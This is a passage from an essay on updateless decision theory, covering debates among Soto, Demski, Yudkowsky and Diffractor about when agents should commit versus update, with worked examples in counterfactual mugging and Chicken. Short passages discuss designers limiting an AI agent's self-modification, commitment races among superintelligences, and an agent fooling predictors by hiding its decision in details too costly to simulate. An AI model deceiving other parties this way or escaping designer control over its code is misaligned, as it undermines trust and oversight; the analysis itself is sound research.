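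*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* rejects some people's inference that designers may as well build agents updateless if agents want to stop updating as soon as they can. The designers already know a good deal about which world they live in, and an agent that commits before learning as much will make sacrifices for worlds the designers know to be unreal. Wyeth wants agents to keep updating at least until they know more than people do, and sees two ways to bring this about. Designers could prevent an agent from modifying itself until then, or they could build one that doesn't want to, perhaps by giving it a prior that makes it wary of self-modification or by making it trust only its designers to change its code. The first approach works only while the restriction holds, because the agent still has an incentive to bind itself. The second needs a prior that makes early commitments look bad and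 later ones look good, and Wyeth doesn't know how to construct one.

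## How much of the gain from early commitment is recovered

Wyeth's difficulty in finding a suitable prior may be general. Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on extending updatelessness to mathematical uncertainty, argued in February 2024 that no rule can tell every agent in advance which information it is safe to respond to. An agent can gain by letting its actions depend on a piece of information or by keeping them independent of it, but Soto thinks it can't get both gains from the same piece. If he is right, open-minded updatelessness is one way of making this choice and can't remove the need for it.

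### Soto's argument

Suppose the counterfactual mugger uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, and the agent hasn't worked the digit out. A policy of paying is still worth $450, but the agent loses this if it calculates the digit and bases its decision on the result. But knowing the digit may also be useful, as in Soto's example of a quiz show host who asks whether it is odd or even.

An agent that knew it would only ever meet the host and the mugger could get both gains by working out the digit for the host and ignoring it when the mugger came. Soto accepts this but argues that agents usually can't list the situations they will face, or what each piece of information will be good for, so they have to decide what to respond to without such a list.

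In the game of Chicken, swerving after a dare is the better policy only if more than a tenth of predictors are crazy, so no fixed rule about responding to dares works in every case. Soto holds that, in general, whether an agent can safely respond to a piece of information depends on which other agents are around and how they will react, and that agents with different priors will reach different answers.

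Learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use doesn't solve the agent's problem. Suppose Alice watches the predictor dare and then decides whether to take the dare into account. If her decision depends on what she saw, she will swerve, and normal predictors will exploit her as they would an updateful agent. Otherwise, she has in effect settled the matter from her prior. She could use some of what she knows to decide whether to use the rest, but then she has the same problem with the part she uses.

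One of Soto's readers proposed updating on the results of calculations but not on observations. This rule never discourages an agent from thinking, and the reader accepted that it would lose out in muggings that use digits of π. Soto objected that philosophers have long doubted there is a sharp line between what people learn by reasoning and what they learn from the world. He also objected that other agents may still exploit anyone who acts on the results of their own calculations. Chicken supports the second objection. If Alice could run the predictor's program and calculate that it will dare, she would have the same reason to swerve as if she had seen it dare, and the predictor would have the same reason to dare.

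Many decision theories lie between complete updatelessness and complete updatefulness, and they differ in what they respond to. Soto and Demski built a framework for agents that learn mathematics over time, and found that it didn't settle what the agent should update on. Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a proposal about which partial commitments look good, given what people now know about game theory. He acknowledges that others think it may achieve more.

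On this view, EA-OMU responds to new ideas and better principles but not to evidence. That distinction is reasonable, but new ideas, like evidence, can give others leverage over an agent. For example, a normal predictor might dare so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors.

### Whether learning can hurt an updateless agent

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent still learns, in the sense that it reacts to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted in that situation. The agent should never need to stay ignorant, unless someone is willing to accept a loss to punish it for knowing something.

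This is correct for any situation the prior covers. The agent can calculate the digit, tell the host, and still pay the mugger. Another reader added that an updateless agent can adopt any policy an updateful agent would follow, so it should do at least as well. This is also true if policies are judged by the agent's own prior, since adding options can't make the best one worse.

Soto agreed with Yudkowsky about this, and said he had exaggerated when he described updateless agents as scared of information. He worries about how an agent decides which actions should depend on which information, because it makes that decision using a prior that may be bad. Suppose two drivers can each commit to daring, and each is 95% sure that the other will give way. Committing seems worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, which is better than losing 1 by swerving, so both commit. Each can then learn that the other has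 committed too, but both follow their policies and ignore this information, so they crash.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often advanced AI systems would have priors like these. As Soto describes it, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to coordinate. Soto answers that some tasks don't get easier as everyone gets cleverer. For example, making a Go program stronger helps it beat humans but not copies of itself. Cleverer negotiators may find better ways to cheat as well as to cooperate. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences could easily avoid commitment races, a judgement he doesn't derive from a model.

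### Whether refusing to revise is arbitrary

Another reply to Soto defends the open-minded rule by separating two cases. In the first, the agent knows of a specific reason why further revision would be harmful. For example, Alice may have heard that a rival plans to feed her misleading ideas. She can include this possibility in her prior, and if it is likely enough, the open-minded rule will itself lead her to stop revising. In the second, she knows of no such reason, so it would be arbitrary to assume that revising will do more harm than good.

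To put invented numbers on the first case, suppose a genuine new idea saves Alice 2 on average, while one that a rival has planted costs her 1. If k is the share of new ideas that are planted, revising is worth

2(1 − k) − k = 2 − 3k,

so she should stop only if more than two thirds of them are planted.

This is a good answer to someone who would keep an old prior out of general caution, because keeping it is also a gamble. It is less effective against Soto, who doesn't recommend keeping the old prior. He claims that the right choice depends on the agent's beliefs, and it still does if the choice is left to the revised prior, as in this reply. In intermediate cases, the agent has some reason to expect harm from new ideas but little basis for estimating k. For example, Alice may know that other drivers would like her to swerve but have no idea how they might persuade her.

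### Gaining from commitment in some cases and learning in others

Soto and Demski discussed the trade-off in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Demski had proposed that agents should update on which prior is correct. Soto asked why this update would be safe, since an agent's view of which beliefs it endorses is one more fact about the world, and others could exploit an agent that changes it. Demski was comfortable assuming this problem away to prove theorems, as long as the resulting theory also behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption is false.

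Demski also thought that an agent could get part of the gain from commitment and part of the gain from using information. It could pay the repeated mugger a limited number of times, or only in some fraction of cases, and so get some of the benefit of commitment without giving up too much in any one branch. He said the agent could "have some cake and eat some too". Soto answered that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but can't do both with any one cake. Soto thought that in each decision the agent either uses the information or stays committed, and that it was misleading to suggest otherwise. Demski didn't see a disagreement, since he had been talking about a series of decisions.

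The two views are compatible, but a series of decisions helps only in certain ways. Suppose an agent will encounter ten digits of π. Five will come up in muggings, where ignoring the digit is worth $450, and five in quizzes that pay $1,000 for a right answer, where using the digit is worth $500 more than guessing.

| How the agent treats the digits | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Ignores all ten | $2,250 |
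| Uses all ten | $2,500 |
| Uses each one with probability ½ | $2,375 on average |
| Sorts them correctly 80% of the time | $3,800 on average |
| Sorts them perfectly | $4,750 |

Choosing at random does no better than using every digit. The agent does better only if it can tell the two kinds of case apart, though here it needs to be right only about 53% of the time. Demski's limited payments cap what the agent can lose in the branch that pays, but they don't raise what it gets on average.

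Soto thinks agents might learn to sort cases by noticing which kinds of ideas are usually safe to explore. He therefore wants researchers to study the actual world people and AI systems live in, including which ways of getting information from people are safe. Demski prefers to start with simplified theory and make its assumptions more realistic over time. He points out that Newton's theory of gravity makes most of the same practical predictions as general relativity.

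### When harmful information is rare

Soto also mentioned unpublished work by Diffractor, which he described as showing that good updateless policies aren't very hard to compute and eventually achieve good payoffs. The result assumes there is little information that the agent would be better off not using. Diffractor began publishing a series of essays on the subject that spring. The first, *UDT1.01*, reports that the attempt to turn updateless decision theory into a workable algorithm didn't fully succeed but did produce the outline of one.

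It also explains why some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose an agent acts three times, with two possible actions each time and one of two possible observations after each of the first two. Its policy has to cover 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies. For each policy, there is a possible world that rewards the agent for having it and punishes the agent for having any other. Whichever policy the agent chooses, it fails in 127 of these worlds. So no algorithm does well in every possible world, and any guarantee has to be limited to some of them.

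*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), another part of the series, divides observations into two kinds. An agent can decide in advance how to respond to a *plannable* observation, but can't or hasn't for an *unplanned* one. Conceiving of a new possibility would normally be unplanned. A later part, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, considers when an agent should defer to its earlier self about such observations. Its algorithm accounts for an action's effects on the future and also, through other parties' predictions, on the past and other branches. If these predictions matter only rarely, effects on the future will probably decide most of what the agent does.

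For example, suppose an agent's *influence* in a given week is how much its action that week changes the probability of some event at time 0, and that its influence across all weeks totals at most 1. Influence can then exceed 1% in fewer than 100 weeks. If the agent's history also keeps a prior probability of at least 1%, a rough comparison of the two figures suggests that effects on time 0 will outweigh effects on its own future in fewer than 100 weeks. After that, a foolish early commitment does limited damage. But most detailed histories are far less probable than 1%, and an agent in a very improbable one could keep deferring to its early self for much longer.

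The limit excludes lizards who care equally about what the agent does in every week of its life. An agent whose world contained such lizards would lose their reward if it assumed the limit held. This fits Soto's view that a solution has to rely on facts about the environment, but it supports Demski's view that theory can identify which facts would be enough.

### Four agents in Chicken

The game of Chicken gives a more exact measure of how much of the gain an open-minded agent keeps. Let q be the true share of crazy predictors, and r the prior probability that Alice gives them once she has thought of them. Suppose that all normal predictors foresee her policy and that she can't randomize. The average payoffs of four kinds of agent are:

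- **Updateful:** −1. It swerves after a dare, so every predictor dares.
- **Late-fixing:** −1. This agent calls itself updateless but fixes its prior only after it has seen the dare. It gives no weight to the normal predictors that would have swerved, so it acts just like the updateful agent.
- **Closed-minded:** −10q. It crashes into every crazy predictor and loses nothing to normal ones.
- **EA-OMU:** −1 if r is above 1/10, and −10q if r is below it.

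The last row of the table gives the best an agent could have done if it had known about both types and the true value of q from the start.

| | q = 2%, r = 2% | q = 30%, r = 30% | q = 2%, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Late-fixing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | −0.2 | −3 | −0.2 |
| EA-OMU | −0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Fully aware optimum | −0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

When crazy predictors make up 2% of the total, an agent that commits to dare gains 0.8 more per game than the updateful agent. EA-OMU keeps all of this gain in the first column and none of it in the third. In the middle column, commitment brings no gain, and EA-OMU avoids the closed-minded agent's extra loss of 2.

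EA-OMU matches the fully aware optimum whenever q and r are on the same side of 1/10, so Alice can reach that optimum even with a quite poor estimate. If 30% of predictors are crazy, she does equally well whether she estimates the figure at 11% or 90%.

Suppose q and r are on opposite sides. If r is too high, Alice swerves when she should dare, and loses 1 − 10q, which is at most 1, compared with never revising her prior. If r is too low, she dares when she should swerve. She can then lose up to 9 more than if she had swerved, but a closed-minded agent would have lost just as much. In this game, then, revising leaves Alice at most 1 worse off than never revising, and can leave her up to 9 better off.

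This favours open-mindedness, but it doesn't make EA-OMU the best choice everywhere. Suppose Alice plays many games, each with q at either 2% or 30%. Her principles put r on the right side of 1/10 in 90% of games of each kind. EA-OMU then averages −0.28 when q is 2% and −1.2 when q is 30%. The results over all games depend on how common each kind is.

| Share of games in which q is 2% | Updateful | Closed-minded | EA-OMU |
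|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **−1** | −2.72 | −1.11 |
| 50% | −1 | −1.60 | **−0.74** |
| 99% | −1 | **−0.23** | −0.29 |

Each agent outperforms the other two in one row, although Alice's principles are equally reliable in all three. These results illustrate Soto's point. If Alice knew the share of each kind of game and how often her principles err, she could build both into her prior, and EA-OMU would then do at least as well as the other two agents in every row. So Yudkowsky is also right that information doesn't harm an updateless agent with a good enough prior, but Alice would need to know a lot about her world to have such a prior.

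Averages also leave out the risk of ruin. Soto compares full updatelessness to betting everything on one's prior, and notes that gamblers who stake only part of their wealth tend to last longer. When q is 2%, an agent that always dares has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 games without a crash. If a crash would permanently disable the agent, a payoff of −10 may understate the harm. But an updateful agent loses 1 in every game, and Soto accepts that such agents might lose most of their resources to exploiters.

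### What predictors have to foresee

The first column of the four-agent table depends on normal predictors knowing that Alice will still dare after she has revised her prior. Suppose instead that only a share f of them foresee this. The rest assume that anyone willing to reconsider will swerve, so they dare. If Alice dares too, her average payoff is

−10 × [q + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

With q at 2% and f at 90%, this is about −1.18, which is worse than swerving. Daring is better only if f is above about 92%. Macé and colleagues count predictors that dare by mistake as crazy, so a well-informed Alice would include them in r, put r at nearly 12%, and swerve. Her revised prior would be accurate, but she would lose the gain of 0.8.

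*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* identifies the same problem in a general argument for deciding later. Let V(a) be the value that an agent's later self will assign to action a. Then

E[maxₐ V(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a)],

so the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the choice to its later self. The argument assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than taking the same action later. That is false if an opponent can see present commitments but can't work out what the later self will do. If Alice throws out her steering wheel, such an opponent swerves. If she keeps it and privately intends to dare, he dares, and they crash.

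An open-minded Alice is harder to predict than a closed-minded one. She could make prediction easier by publishing her principles for setting priors, but others would need a reason to believe that she follows them. They may be right to doubt it, because in counterfactual mugging an agent that pays expects $450, while one that fools the being into expecting payment and then refuses expects $500. One of Soto's readers described how an agent might try this, by basing its decision on obscure details of its past that would take too much computation for anyone else to simulate.

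If r is above 1/10, Alice does better when normal predictors don't foresee her revised policy. If they expect her to dare whatever happens, they swerve. She then swerves only for crazy predictors, and with q at 30% she loses an average of 0.3 instead of 1. An open-minded agent therefore needs others to predict it accurately if it keeps its commitment after revising its prior, but gains from their mistakes if it drops the commitment.
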